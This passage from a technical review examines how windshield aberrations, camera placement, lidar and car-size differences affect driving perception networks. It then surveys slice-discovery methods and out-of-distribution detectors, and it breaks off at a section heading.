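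The first network was a version of HRNet that Google had trained to label every pixel of pictures from KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. KITTI's camera was on the roof of the car, so its pictures contain no windshield blur, whereas most driving data come from cameras behind glass and already include an unknown amount of blur. The second network, CARIAD's own, uses one shared set of early layers to label pixels, find blocked parts of the camera's view, and detect traffic lights, traffic signs and vehicles. Wolf and colleagues tested each simulated windshield on 40 pictures with HRNet and on 20 with CARIAD's network.

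Performance fell as the aberrations grew. Wolf and colleagues then asked which measurement of the glass would have predicted the loss, and compared four.

**Refractive power** is the traditional measure in windshield inspection. It gives the strength with which the glass focuses or spreads parallel rays, as a weak lens would. In mathematical terms it is the curvature of the map along one direction:

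$$D_x = \frac{\partial^2 W}{\partial x^2}$$

Inspectors usually take the larger absolute value of the horizontal and vertical results.

**Contrast transfer at one frequency** is a single value of the modulation transfer function (MTF). Blur makes black and white stripes look greyer in a camera image, and MTF(*k*) is the share of their contrast that remains for stripes of fineness *k*. Suppliers have started to set requirements at half the Nyquist frequency, where each pair of dark and light stripes covers four pixels.

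**The Strehl ratio** uses the whole contrast curve. It divides the area under the curve by the area for the same camera with perfect optics, written here as MTF₀:

$$SR = \frac{\int \text{MTF}(k)\,dk}{\int \text{MTF}_0(k)\,dk}$$

Dividing the brightness at the centre of the blurred spot by the brightness at the centre of the perfect spot gives the same number.

**Optical informative gain**, which Wolf and colleagues introduced, squares the curve first, and so depends more on the shape of the spot:

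$$OIG = \frac{\int \text{MTF}(k)^2\,dk}{\int \text{MTF}_0(k)^2\,dk}$$

The Strehl ratio and optical informative gain tracked HRNet's labelling scores (IoU) to within the uncertainty of the test. Refractive power and contrast at half-Nyquist did not determine the scores, since windshields with the same value of either could produce quite different results. CARIAD's network also performed more similarly with windshields that had similar Strehl ratios than with windshields that had similar contrast at half-Nyquist.

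A windshield can pass a refractive power inspection and still blur the picture. One example is a windshield with W = *cxy*, one of the two kinds of astigmatism. Inspectors record only the second derivatives along *x* and *y*, and both are zero. Along the diagonal, the map becomes *cs*²/2, where *s* is the distance from the centre, so its curvature there is *c*, which causes the blur.

Contrast at a single frequency fails for a different reason. When blur is mild, contrast falls steadily as the stripes get finer, so one point gives a good idea of the rest of the curve, but strong blur can make contrast drop nearly to zero and rise again. A badly blurred picture may then have more contrast at half-Nyquist than a less blurred one whose curve dips there.

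### Better glass and worse results

Wolf later added a third network, trained on pictures from Audi, and tested it on 196 images per windshield. He compared three optical measures with IoU, using a rank correlation that is near 0 when two quantities are unrelated and near 1 when one determines the other. The correlation was 0.75 for both the Strehl ratio and optical informative gain, and 0.54 for contrast at half-Nyquist.

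This network's IoU peaked at about the average amount of blur in its training pictures, rather than with perfect glass. A competence region can therefore centre on the equipment that recorded the training data, and a developer who orders clearer windshields may move the input away from that centre. Wolf advises including aberrations in the training data as often as they occur in production.

Blur also made HRNet more overconfident. Wolf and colleagues compared the network's confidence in its labels with how often those labels were correct. The average gap was already 15.6 percentage points on clear pictures, and it grew with blur because accuracy fell about ten times as much as confidence. A monitor that relies on a drop in the network's confidence would therefore give little warning, although separate monitors might do better. In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and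 Ulrich (2024) reduced the gap significantly by supplying measurements of the optics to the part of the software that adjusts the confidence. This works only if someone has measured that car's optics.

These studies provide little evidence of how common harmful windshields are. Their simulated windshields cover a range of aberrations evenly, whereas a factory would presumably produce many good windshields and few very bad ones. In *Impact of Windshield Optical Aberrations on Visual Range Camera Based Classification Tasks*, Krebs, Müller and Braun (2021) measured one good and one poor sample of real laminated safety glass, applied the corresponding blur to test pictures, and ran a network trained on unblurred ones. The poor sample lowered traffic-sign classification accuracy by up to ten percentage points, while the good sample had a negligible effect. The risk to a fleet therefore depends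 heavily on how many of its windshields resemble the poor sample.

A network that passes the usual robustness benchmarks for blur could still be sensitive to astigmatism. In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) criticise these benchmarks for treating blur as simple defocus, when real optics produce spots of many shapes.

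### Camera position and field of view

A camera's angle matters because software often works out distance from an object's position in the image. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the base of an object 30 metres away appears 2.9 degrees below the horizontal. If the camera has tilted down by one degree and the software still assumes the old angle, the software calculates 1.9 degrees and places the object 46 metres away. Calibration, which measures each camera's actual position and angle, can correct this geometric error, but may not correct what the network has learned about how objects look from one viewpoint.

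In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) tested two networks that combine images from several cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. They used the CARLA simulator to vary only the cameras' heights and angles, producing 36 datasets with 1.8 million images in total. Lowering the cameras' pitch by 10 degrees reduced intersection over union (IoU) by 17% in their main example. Camera pitch could plausibly differ by that many degrees between a low car and a tall van, though a loose bracket would cause a far smaller change.

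Collecting and labelling new data for every vehicle type would be very expensive, so Klinghoffer and colleagues used software to redraw existing images from the new viewpoint and trained on those. This recovered only 14.7% of the lost IoU on average. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, took a similar approach with newer rendering methods and compared one camera arrangement on two types of vehicle. They report that converting the training data closed much of the performance gap, and warn that one model may not work across a whole fleet without such a conversion.

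The broadest comparison is *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The researchers replayed the same simulated scenes with 14 camera arrangements on an SUV, a sports car, a fire engine and a heavy truck. They trained four kinds of detector on one arrangement at a time and tested them on the others. Three of the four lost nearly all their accuracy when the field of view changed. One controlled comparison was between cameras with 65-degree and 90-degree fields of view, mounted in the same places.

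Training on a mixture of camera arrangements only partly solved the problem. Bader and colleagues trained one detector on six arrangements, keeping the total amount of data the same, and tested it on three new ones. Its accuracy was 38%, 71% and 48% lower than that of detectors trained specifically for those three. The detectors were small and performed poorly even on their own arrangements, with an average precision of at most 0.163 out of 1, so a production system might lose much less. The images were also simulated, but road, weather and traffic were identical in every comparison, so the cameras' geometry almost certainly caused the losses.

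Bader and colleagues also tried to predict the loss from calibration data alone. Their formula pairs each camera with its closest counterpart in the other arrangement, sums the weighted differences in position, angle and field of view, and adds a penalty if the number of cameras differs. Its ranking of new arrangements correlated fairly well with the measured losses for three detectors (0.72 to 0.80), but only weakly for the fourth (0.10).

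The researchers conclude from the fitted weights that camera position matters most. This seems doubtful, because a weight per metre is not comparable with a weight per degree. When they removed field of view from the formula, the correlation dropped by about 0.4 for two of the detectors, while removing position barely affected those two. Position was crucial for only one detector. A developer could use such a formula to decide which vehicles to test first, but would have to fit and check it for their own network.

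### Image processing and compression

An image processor can erase a difference that a network needs to detect an object. For example, a grey coat may have a pixel value of 92 and the wall behind it a value of 85, on a scale of 256 levels. If the processor reduces the scale to 16 levels, each covers 16 of the old values, so the coat and the wall both fall into the level from 80 to 95 and the edge between them disappears. Strong compression has a similar effect on faint, fine detail, which is often all that an image shows of a distant pedestrian.

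*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on camera images damaged in eight ways, including a reduced colour scale, excess brightness, darkness, motion blur, lost frames and the failure of whole cameras. Networks that did well on clean images generally also did well on damaged ones, but the share of accuracy they lost varied considerably. Using a long sequence of earlier frames greatly improved robustness. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by the same group, extended the comparison to 33 networks, each at three levels of damage, and again found that using earlier frames improved robustness.

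This evidence is weaker than that from the camera experiments. Reducing the colour scale of a finished picture only roughly approximates changing a processor's settings, because a real processor makes several adjustments at once and can change them from frame to frame. Earlier frames may also help less with poor settings than with a single lost frame, since a badly chosen sharpening setting affects every frame in the sequence.

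### Lidars, countries and the size of cars

Networks often perform badly on data from another company's lidar. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that the main cause was differences in car size between regions, not the lidar. Wang and colleagues trained a detector called PointRCNN on each of five public datasets and tested it on all five. KITTI came from Karlsruhe, Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo came from American cities, and nuScenes came from Boston and Singapore. The lidars differed in number, beams and position.

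A car counted as detected only if the predicted three-dimensional box had an IoU above 0.7 with the true one. A box in the right place but 13% too large in length, width and height has an IoU of 0.69, so it counts as a miss. With a threshold below 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the detector trained on KITTI. The detectors trained elsewhere were finding the cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size around them.

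The sizes came from the training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup over five metres long, and in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four metres. A lidar usually measures only the near side of a car, so the network has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they resized the cars in the training scenes to match the average size in the new place and trained the detector further on those scenes. In the other, they trained it further on ten labelled scenes from the new place. The table gives average precision in percent for fully visible cars within 30 metres.

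| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Car sizes adjusted | Ten new scenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 33.9 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 82.5 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 13.4 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 82.5 |

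Adjusting for average car size closed between a quarter and two thirds of the gap. Wang and colleagues also gave each detected car a box of the correct size, without moving or turning it. This raised the score to 77.1% for detectors trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and to 78.2% for the reverse, close to the scores of detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. Detectors trained on Argoverse and tested on KITTI reached only 59.2%, so something other than size accounted for much of that loss.

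The lidar is one possible reason a detector's accuracy changes between datasets. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams spread over 27 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 76 centimetres apart at 50 metres, and a car 1.5 metres tall gets about two rows of points. KITTI's 64-beam lidar gives the same car about four. Having few beams seems to do more harm when a detector is used than when it is trained. Judged on boxes seen from above, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4% on its own dataset and 78.8% on Waymo's, while the one trained on Waymo's scored 90.1% on its own and 55.5% on nuScenes. But the datasets also differ in streets, weather and traffic, and the experiment did not vary lidar brightness, mounting or firmware separately, so it can't show how much each contributes.

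Car size is a property of the traffic, and PAS 1883 is too coarse to capture it. Dividing vehicles by length would isolate the problem, and the types of motor vehicle in the draft scope for BSI's newer guide might partly do this. Limiting an ODD to one country would also help, but only until large pickups became common there. A wrongly sized box is a less serious error than a missing car, although underestimating a pickup's length could matter when the automated vehicle pulls in ahead of it.

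### Fixing the hardware by specification

A developer can reasonably reply that most of these factors belong in a parts list, not the ODD. The lidar has a known number of beams, the camera has a design height and field of view, and the windshield has tolerances. An ODD doesn't need an attribute for windshield curvature if the developer specifies the windshield, tests the network with it and installs nothing else. This argument is convincing for large differences. Developers don't replace a 64-beam lidar with a 32-beam one by accident, and a company that moves its software from a sports car to a truck knows it has to test again.

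The argument is weaker for small differences between parts, because a tolerance protects the network only if it limits the right quantity. According to *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (Wolf, Ulrich and Braun, 2023), suppliers test windshields at the end of the production line, before installation, because testing each one thoroughly after assembly would cost too much. For decades the standard was whether a person could see well enough through the glass. The established measure, refractive power, misses some of the aberrations that affect networks.

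Measuring contrast at the supplier doesn't solve the problem, because the windshield's effect depends on the lens. If the lens focuses slightly in front of the sensor at some point in the picture, and the glass shifts the focus slightly back, the two errors cancel. When Wolf put a standard windshield in front of a real camera, contrast at half-Nyquist fell from 52% to 39% in the vertical direction but rose from about 46% to 53% in the horizontal direction. A windshield that improves the picture with one camera might therefore worsen it with another of the same model, if their lenses differ slightly.

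Wolf proposes setting limits on the aberrations themselves. Stricter limits would make it harder for manufacturers to balance optical quality against other requirements, such as how the glass breaks when a head hits it. Fitting the windshield also changes its shape and internal tension after the supplier has measured it. Measurements from two sites are hard to compare, even with nominally identical equipment, because contrast readings depend on lighting, distance to the target and camera settings.

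Specifications also describe the car when it is new. Over the years, glass collects scratches and stone chips, and a lens may drift out of focus. Dirt can change the picture within minutes. Wipers and heating can help clear the view of a camera behind the windshield, which is one reason carmakers avoid mounting cameras on the roof. CARIAD's network can detect blocked parts of the view, but it might miss a thin, even film of grease that blocks nothing completely. An image-level descriptor that continuously measures sharpness or contrast would be more likely to detect the film.

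Repairs can undo the match between network and equipment. A replacement windshield has its own pattern of aberrations, and if the workshop has to remove the camera to fit it, the camera may go back at a slightly different angle. Recalibration can correct the angle, as in the example of the object at 30 metres, but it doesn't remove the blur from the new glass, which the workshop is unlikely to have the equipment to measure.

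Software updates can change the sensor data even when the hardware stays the same. New firmware may discard faint lidar returns that the network had learned to use, or a new image-processor setting may make night images look better to engineers but less like the images the network was trained on. A developer can freeze the software versions, or treat each update as a new sensor and repeat the tests. Repeating them is fairly easy if the developer has stored the raw sensor readings, because it can run the new processing on old drives and compare the detections. If it has kept only processed or compressed images, it can't recreate what the new settings would have produced and has to record the scenes again.

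## Searching test data for groups of failures

The experiments on backgrounds, patches and windshields each began with a suspected factor. An engineer who has no particular factor in mind can run the network on a large test set, collect its errors and look for something they have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery. A slice is a subset of the test data, and it is weak if the network's error rate on it is well above average. To be useful, a weak slice must also have a common property that an engineer can recognise, such as "pedestrians partly hidden behind parked cars". Without this requirement, the set of all errors would be the weakest slice, with an error rate of 100%, but finding it would not help explain the errors.

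These searches can estimate how many of a network's errors occur under conditions people have named. They also use ordinary recordings rather than edited images, so each factor appears in the data as often as it occurred where the cars drove.

### Two ways to search

The first method starts from a list of attributes, such as a pedestrian's age and clothing colour. Engineers label every object in the test set with a value for each attribute and record whether the network detected it. A program then calculates the error rate for each value, each pair of values, and so on. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 values, 144 pairs and 672 triples.

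Ranking slices by error rate alone would put tiny groups at the top, because one missed pedestrian in a group of one is an error rate of 100%. SliceLine, a search program from 2021, therefore subtracts a penalty for small size:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\frac{e_S - e}{e} - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n - |S|}{|S|}$$

Here *e*<sub>S</sub> is the error rate in the slice, *e* the average error rate, |*S*| the number of objects in the slice and *n* the number in the test set. With the usual α of 0.95, a slice that holds 10% of the objects and has twice the average error rate scores 0.5. A slice with the same error rate but only 1% of the objects scores −4. It would need more than six times the average error rate to score above zero. The penalty helps exclude slices whose high error rates are due to chance, but it also makes the search miss rare conditions, which may be the most dangerous.

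In the second method, a program looks for clusters of images that the network processes similarly and that have a high error rate. It measures similarity by comparing the numbers that the images produce in the network's inner layers. A person or a language model then looks at a cluster and tries to name it. Because this method doesn't start from a list, it can find a weakness that nobody thought to include, but the cluster may have no obvious name.

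### Automatic labels and their errors

Few driving datasets record each pedestrian's age or clothing, and adding such labels by hand is expensive. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) generated the labels with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers. Its developers trained it on captioned pictures, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. To label a pedestrian's clothing, a program compares the cropped picture with a phrase for dark clothes and a phrase for bright ones, and chooses the closer match.

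CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually hide weaknesses. If a network fails on hats, and many of the pictures that CLIP labels "hat" show bare heads, the error rate for the label will be lower than the true rate for hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this dilution with

$$P(\text{error} \mid S) \approx \frac{P(\text{error} \mid C)\,p_{\neg C} - P(\text{error} \mid \neg C)\,(1 - p_C)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

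*S* means that the property is present, and *C* means that CLIP reports it. The precision *p*<sub>C</sub> is the share of positive labels that are right, and *p*<sub>¬C</sub> is the same for negative labels. The researchers estimated both for road images by checking 60 pictures per value by hand. Suppose 60% of "hat" labels and 99% of "no hat" labels are right, and the network errs on 33% of the cases labeled "hat" and 4% of those labeled "no hat". The corrected error rate for hats is then (0.33 × 0.99 − 0.04 × 0.40) / 0.59, or about 53%.

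The formula fails when the labels are little better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard slices where this happens. The formula also assumes that the network errs equally often on the hats CLIP recognises and the hats it misses. Their experiments showed that this is not always true, and both models may well fail on a dim, half-hidden figure. They derived extra terms for this dependence but left them out of the search, because estimating them would take too much manual work. On artificial data with poor labels, the corrected error rates were either close to the true ones or too high, while the uncorrected ones were too low. They consider overestimates preferable to underestimates for safety purposes.

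Labelling the attributes of an actual ODD is no easier. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four vision-language models on 232 concepts, most of them from ISO 34503, including road markings, signs and types of weather. They used ten pictures per concept, chosen to show it clearly. The best model named the right concept in 73% of pictures, with elaborate instructions. Given only a plain list of the concepts, GPT-4o was right in 40%. Ünal and colleagues judge such models good enough for checking recordings offline with human supervision, but not for monitoring an ODD on board. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but ordinary driving footage is rarely as clear as the hand-picked pictures.

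### Hats on celebrity faces

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, because they needed reliable labels and it has human annotations. They ran a general-purpose image classifier on the photographs and counted any answer other than "person" as an error. The classifier was right 94.4% of the time. They then searched nine attributes, including age, beard, glasses and hat, once with CLIP's labels and once with the human annotations as a reference.

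All seven of the top slices in the corrected search involved hats, and they included the top six from the reference search. The error rates were less accurate than the ranking:

| Slice | CLIP labels, uncorrected | CLIP labels, corrected | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

Without the correction, the search's top slice was people with hats and pale skin. CLIP labels pale skin badly, and the corrected search discarded that slice as invalid.

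The classifier often gave the label "artifact" (a man-made object), which is a defensible description of a hat. Part of this weakness may therefore come from limiting the classifier to one label per picture. A pedestrian detector is not limited to labeling either the person or the hat.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three methods that use no predefined attributes. Spotlight clusters the tested network's internal representations but doesn't name the clusters. Domino and SVM-FD search CLIP's representations instead, then add a written description to what they find. The researchers compared each method's top slice with the top five reference slices using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of images two sets share divided by the number that are in at least one of them, and it ranges from 0 for sets with no images in common to 1 for identical sets.

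| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Jaccard coefficient with the five reference slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 |

Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest the low overlap may mean these methods found weaknesses outside the nine attributes that made up the ODD in this test. But they object that such a finding is hard to act on, because a developer who can't say what a slice contains doesn't know what data to collect.

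The coefficients are weaker evidence of new weaknesses than they look, because sets of very different sizes can't score highly even if one contains the other. The fifth reference slice contains 9,795 people who wear hats and are not bald. A coefficient of 0.31 with that slice means that Spotlight's top slice of 4,050 images includes about 3,300 of them. At least four fifths of Spotlight's slice were therefore people in hats, so Spotlight had mostly found the same weakness without naming it. SVM-FD's description was "a photo of a person wearing a hat".

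Only about a third of Domino's top slice came from that reference slice. But Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, so it probably combined errors with several causes, and descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person" don't help identify them. Domino's fifth slice, with 2,307 pictures, apparently of sportspeople, is a better candidate for a weakness outside the list. Its error rate was 18%, about three times the average. None of the nine attributes covers sport, although some of those people may have been wearing caps.

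Whether the objection about acting on unnamed slices holds also depends on the action. A developer could collect more training data without naming the slice, by having a program select new recordings whose internal numbers lie close to the cluster. But the developer would need a name to exclude the condition from an ODD or to tell a test driver to look for it.

### Pedestrians on roads and near railways

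Gannamaneni and colleagues then searched for weaknesses in three networks that detect or outline pedestrians. They tested one on Berkeley's driving images, one on Cityscapes images of urban streets, and one on railway scenes from RailSem19. The attributes were gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and size in the image, plus occlusion for the Berkeley images and whether the person was a construction worker for RailSem19. They call this list an ODD, but it goes well beyond PAS 1883. Under the rule used for crashes and recalls, a weakness tied to age would count as "too coarse" and one tied to blur as "absent".

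They reported the top five slices for each network, and the share of errors outside those slices can be calculated from their figures. In the Berkeley data, for example, all five slices lie within the group labelled "not blurry", which made up 34.4% of pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 12.6%, against an average of 5.7%. That group therefore accounts for 0.344 × 12.6 / 5.7, or 76%, of the errors. The other 24% lie outside the group, and so outside all five slices.

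| Dataset | Average error rate | Weakest of the five slices | Pedestrians in the five slices | Errors outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden: 22% | 34% | 24% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin: 10% | 13% | 47% |
| RailSem19 | 64% | Young, dark skin: 100% | At most 45% | At least 40% |

A few named attributes therefore identified groups that contained a large share of the errors. This is evidence that at least some failures are related to attributes people can describe. It also supports listing object-level attributes, which identified these groups without using weather or road type.

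However, some of the errors outside the slices would fall into a sixth or seventh slice, and others may have been borderline cases with no particular cause, so these errors are not a measure of unlisted factors. An attribute also doesn't explain every error inside its slice. In the weakest Berkeley slice, the detector found 78% of the pedestrians, and the label "not blurry, partly hidden" doesn't distinguish them from the 22% it missed. There is also a formal limit on how much of a network's behaviour any set of attributes can explain.

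The researchers left out pedestrians who appeared small in the image because CLIP and people both label them poorly, they tend to be farther away and so less urgent, and size affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the results. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the percentages apply only to larger pedestrians. The percentages also cover only missed pedestrians, since describing everything a network might mistake for a pedestrian would take a far longer list.

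Label noise is a more serious problem. It is odd that a detector should do worse on sharp pictures than on blurred ones. In the Berkeley data, CLIP's "not blurry" label was right only 48% of the time and its "blurry" label 71% of the time. With those rates, the correction divides the difference in error rate between the two groups by 0.19, which multiplies it by about five. A gap of two percentage points, which could have many causes, would become one of more than ten. The 24% figure relies on this correction, so it is quite uncertain.

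The railway figures show more clearly that something is wrong. They list the network's error rate for young people with dark skin as 100%, but the reported difference from the average implies about 110%. The formula evidently gave a value above 100%, and the researchers or their software capped it at 100%.

The labels also complicate the findings about people. Only 55% of CLIP's "dark skin" labels for Cityscapes pedestrians were right. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that the dataset has many grey-toned scenes, and CLIP may have given that label to people standing in shadow, who would be harder to detect whatever their skin colour. The railway network's weakness on young people is more plausible because a detector also did worse on children in simulation, but only 42% of the "young" labels in the railway data were right.

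### Describing a slice correctly

The clustering methods depend on someone looking at a group of pictures and working out what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to recognise everyday objects and gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures. All the pictures in a group contained the same kind of object, such as a train or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the network's errors. The students wrote descriptions of the pictures they thought the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

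Johnson and colleagues then looked for more pictures that matched each description and ran the network on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 matched enough pictures to check.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
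| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Domino is therefore useful, but an engineer who acted on every description of its slices would be wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were no more likely to be correct (60%) than all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices (61%). This is probably because these programs select errors. A network that finds 95% of people with umbrellas would miss 50 in a test set with 1,000 such people, and a program might put 20 of those misses in one group. Anyone looking at the group would see umbrellas in every picture and conclude that umbrellas were the problem.

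The students also often disagreed. Three students saw each group, and for Domino and PlaneSpot all three gave the same description only 25% of the time. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different ones. Safety engineers who know their own sensors might agree more often, but road scenes contain more possible explanations than a picture of broccoli. Johnson and colleagues recommend checking every description on new data, and looking especially for pictures that contradict it.

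### Names from language models

Newer systems use language models to write the attributes, so nobody has to supply a list or interpret a cluster. HiBug (2023) used a language model to suggest relevant attributes and labelled the data with them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), first released as DebugAgent, also uses the model to compare pairs of pictures for differences and to propose attributes for the background and the whole image as well as the main object. For a white van, the results included "background clutter: high" and "image sharpness: high". These attributes resemble the unlisted factors in the image experiments much more than anything in PAS 1883 does.

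HiBug2 searches combinations efficiently by dropping any group with fewer than ten members, since adding conditions cannot make it larger. On cars and pedestrians in the KITTI street scenes, it found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices for each of four detectors. These are too many to investigate individually, and many may be due to chance. If a detector errs on 10% of objects, a random group of ten has a 7% chance of containing three or more errors, so about 700 of 10,000 such groups would have at least three times the average error rate.

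The weakest tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average between the four detectors. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty is inherent in the task, such as finding small or hidden objects. That may be right, but all four detectors were tested on the same pictures, so a small slice that happened to contain several difficult pictures would look weak for every detector.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) argues that many failures depend on relations, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck", which combinations of separate attributes can't express. In its system, a language model writes each hypothesis about such failures as a sentence. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the sentence, and the system keeps the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

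On a benchmark that included KITTI images, 74% of the system's 102 hypotheses matched a weakness that human experts had defined, and the hypotheses covered 90% of those weaknesses. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the weaknesses. The comparison favours sentences over combinations, although the language model that wrote the hypotheses also judged the matches.

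The 90% applies only to failures that experts had already named. Three experts studied the detectors' errors and defined 21 kinds of weakness in words. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error fitted none of the definitions. This let them test cleanly whether a system can recover known weaknesses, but it removed the errors that would show how much the experts' definitions had missed.

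A name may also fit the pictures without being the reason for the errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that this is a general risk when a separate language model supplies the names, because that model isn't connected to the tested network's calculations. They work with networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then choose the answer from those concepts alone. Changing one concept and recalculating the answer shows whether that concept caused the error. This is much stronger evidence than a matching caption, but the method works only for networks built this way. It also doesn't show why the network predicted a concept wrongly. If the network wrongly predicted "no person", the method could trace the missed pedestrian to that concept, but not to the grey coat or smeared lens that led to the wrong prediction.

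### Correlations, and conditions missing from the test set

A slice found by the other methods shows only a correlation in one test set. Pedestrians in dark clothing may also be more common at night or farther from the camera, and any of these could cause the errors. Adding conditions to the slice doesn't identify the cause. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which applies SliceLine to language models, treats the slices it finds as candidates and warns that a long combination of properties is not separate evidence for each one. To find the cause, a researcher still needs edited images or matched cases.

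Retraining provides a partial test of such a group. After finding that a detector often missed bicycles partly hidden by people, Zhang and colleagues retrained it with extra weight on such pictures. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 on a 100-point scale. Ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures raised it only to 28.6. The group was evidently useful for improving the detector, but this result does not establish that the person in front of the bicycle was the exact cause of the failures.

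A search cannot find a factor that is missing from the test set or never varies within it. Feldman and colleagues found no emergency vehicles with flashing lights among the Berkeley collection's night images, so searching those images could not have revealed that such lights disturb detectors. If one car recorded all the test data, every image was taken through the same windshield, and there is no second group for comparing error rates. Zhang and colleagues reported a milder problem: too few cars were heavily hidden by trees for their system to reach a conclusion.

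Chen and colleagues tried to get around this limit by predicting more weak slices. One method replaces a value in a known weak slice with a similar value, and the other asks a language model for combinations that are likely to cause errors. On the predicted slices, a detector's performance was 65% below its overall level with the first method and 18% below with the second. However, both methods recombine attributes already on the list, so neither would predict failures from a warped windshield unless the list had an attribute for the windshield.

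## Benchmarks of detectors for unfamiliar inputs

If a factor is missing from the test data, a vehicle may first encounter it while carrying passengers. Many researchers hope that an on-board monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, could catch it then. The detector would run beside the perception network and score how much each input differs from the training data. A high score would make the vehicle slow down, rely on other sensors or stop. This approach is appealing because nobody has to name the factor in advance. Warped glass, a strange vehicle and a smeared lens could all raise the same score, and the description of the operational design domain (ODD) could stay as coarse as it is now.

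A detector for unfamiliar inputs can catch failures caused by factors missing from the operating-domain description only if those factors make inputs look unfamiliar to the detector and the perception network errs mainly on unfamiliar inputs. Most benchmarks measure only how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, and they usually test it on new kinds of object rather than on image distortions such as those caused by warped glass.

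### How detectors score an input

The simplest detectors use the network's own output. A classifier computes a number *z*<sub>c</sub> for each class *c* and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, a step called softmax. The maximum softmax method scores an input by how far the highest probability falls short of 1:

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The detector flags the input if *S*(*x*) reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a classifier knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the threshold is 0.3. For a clear picture of a car, the three numbers are 4, 1 and 0. The highest probability is 0.94 and the score is 0.06, so the detector accepts the picture. A horse-drawn carriage produces 2, 1 and 0, which gives a score of 0.33, and the detector flags it. But a carriage that looks enough like a car to produce 4, 1 and 0 would also score 0.06, and the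 detector would accept it.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, and training images of the same class tend to get similar lists. The detector calculates how far a new image's list is from the average for the nearest class, or from the lists of the nearest individual training images. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, also accounts for how widely the training images' lists spread in each direction.

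Reconstruction methods use a separate network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the difference between the original and the copy is the score. An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task, and strong disagreement between their outputs suggests an unfamiliar input. A version that needs less computation, called dropout, runs one network several times with different parts randomly switched off.

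These scores respond to different kinds of uncertainty. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that output scores mostly reflect noise in the data, while ensembles and dropout approximate the uncertainty that comes from too little training data. A pedestrian too blurred for anyone to identify is an example of noise. If the training set contained no electric scooters, an output score may not react to one.

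### Two meanings of a 95% rate

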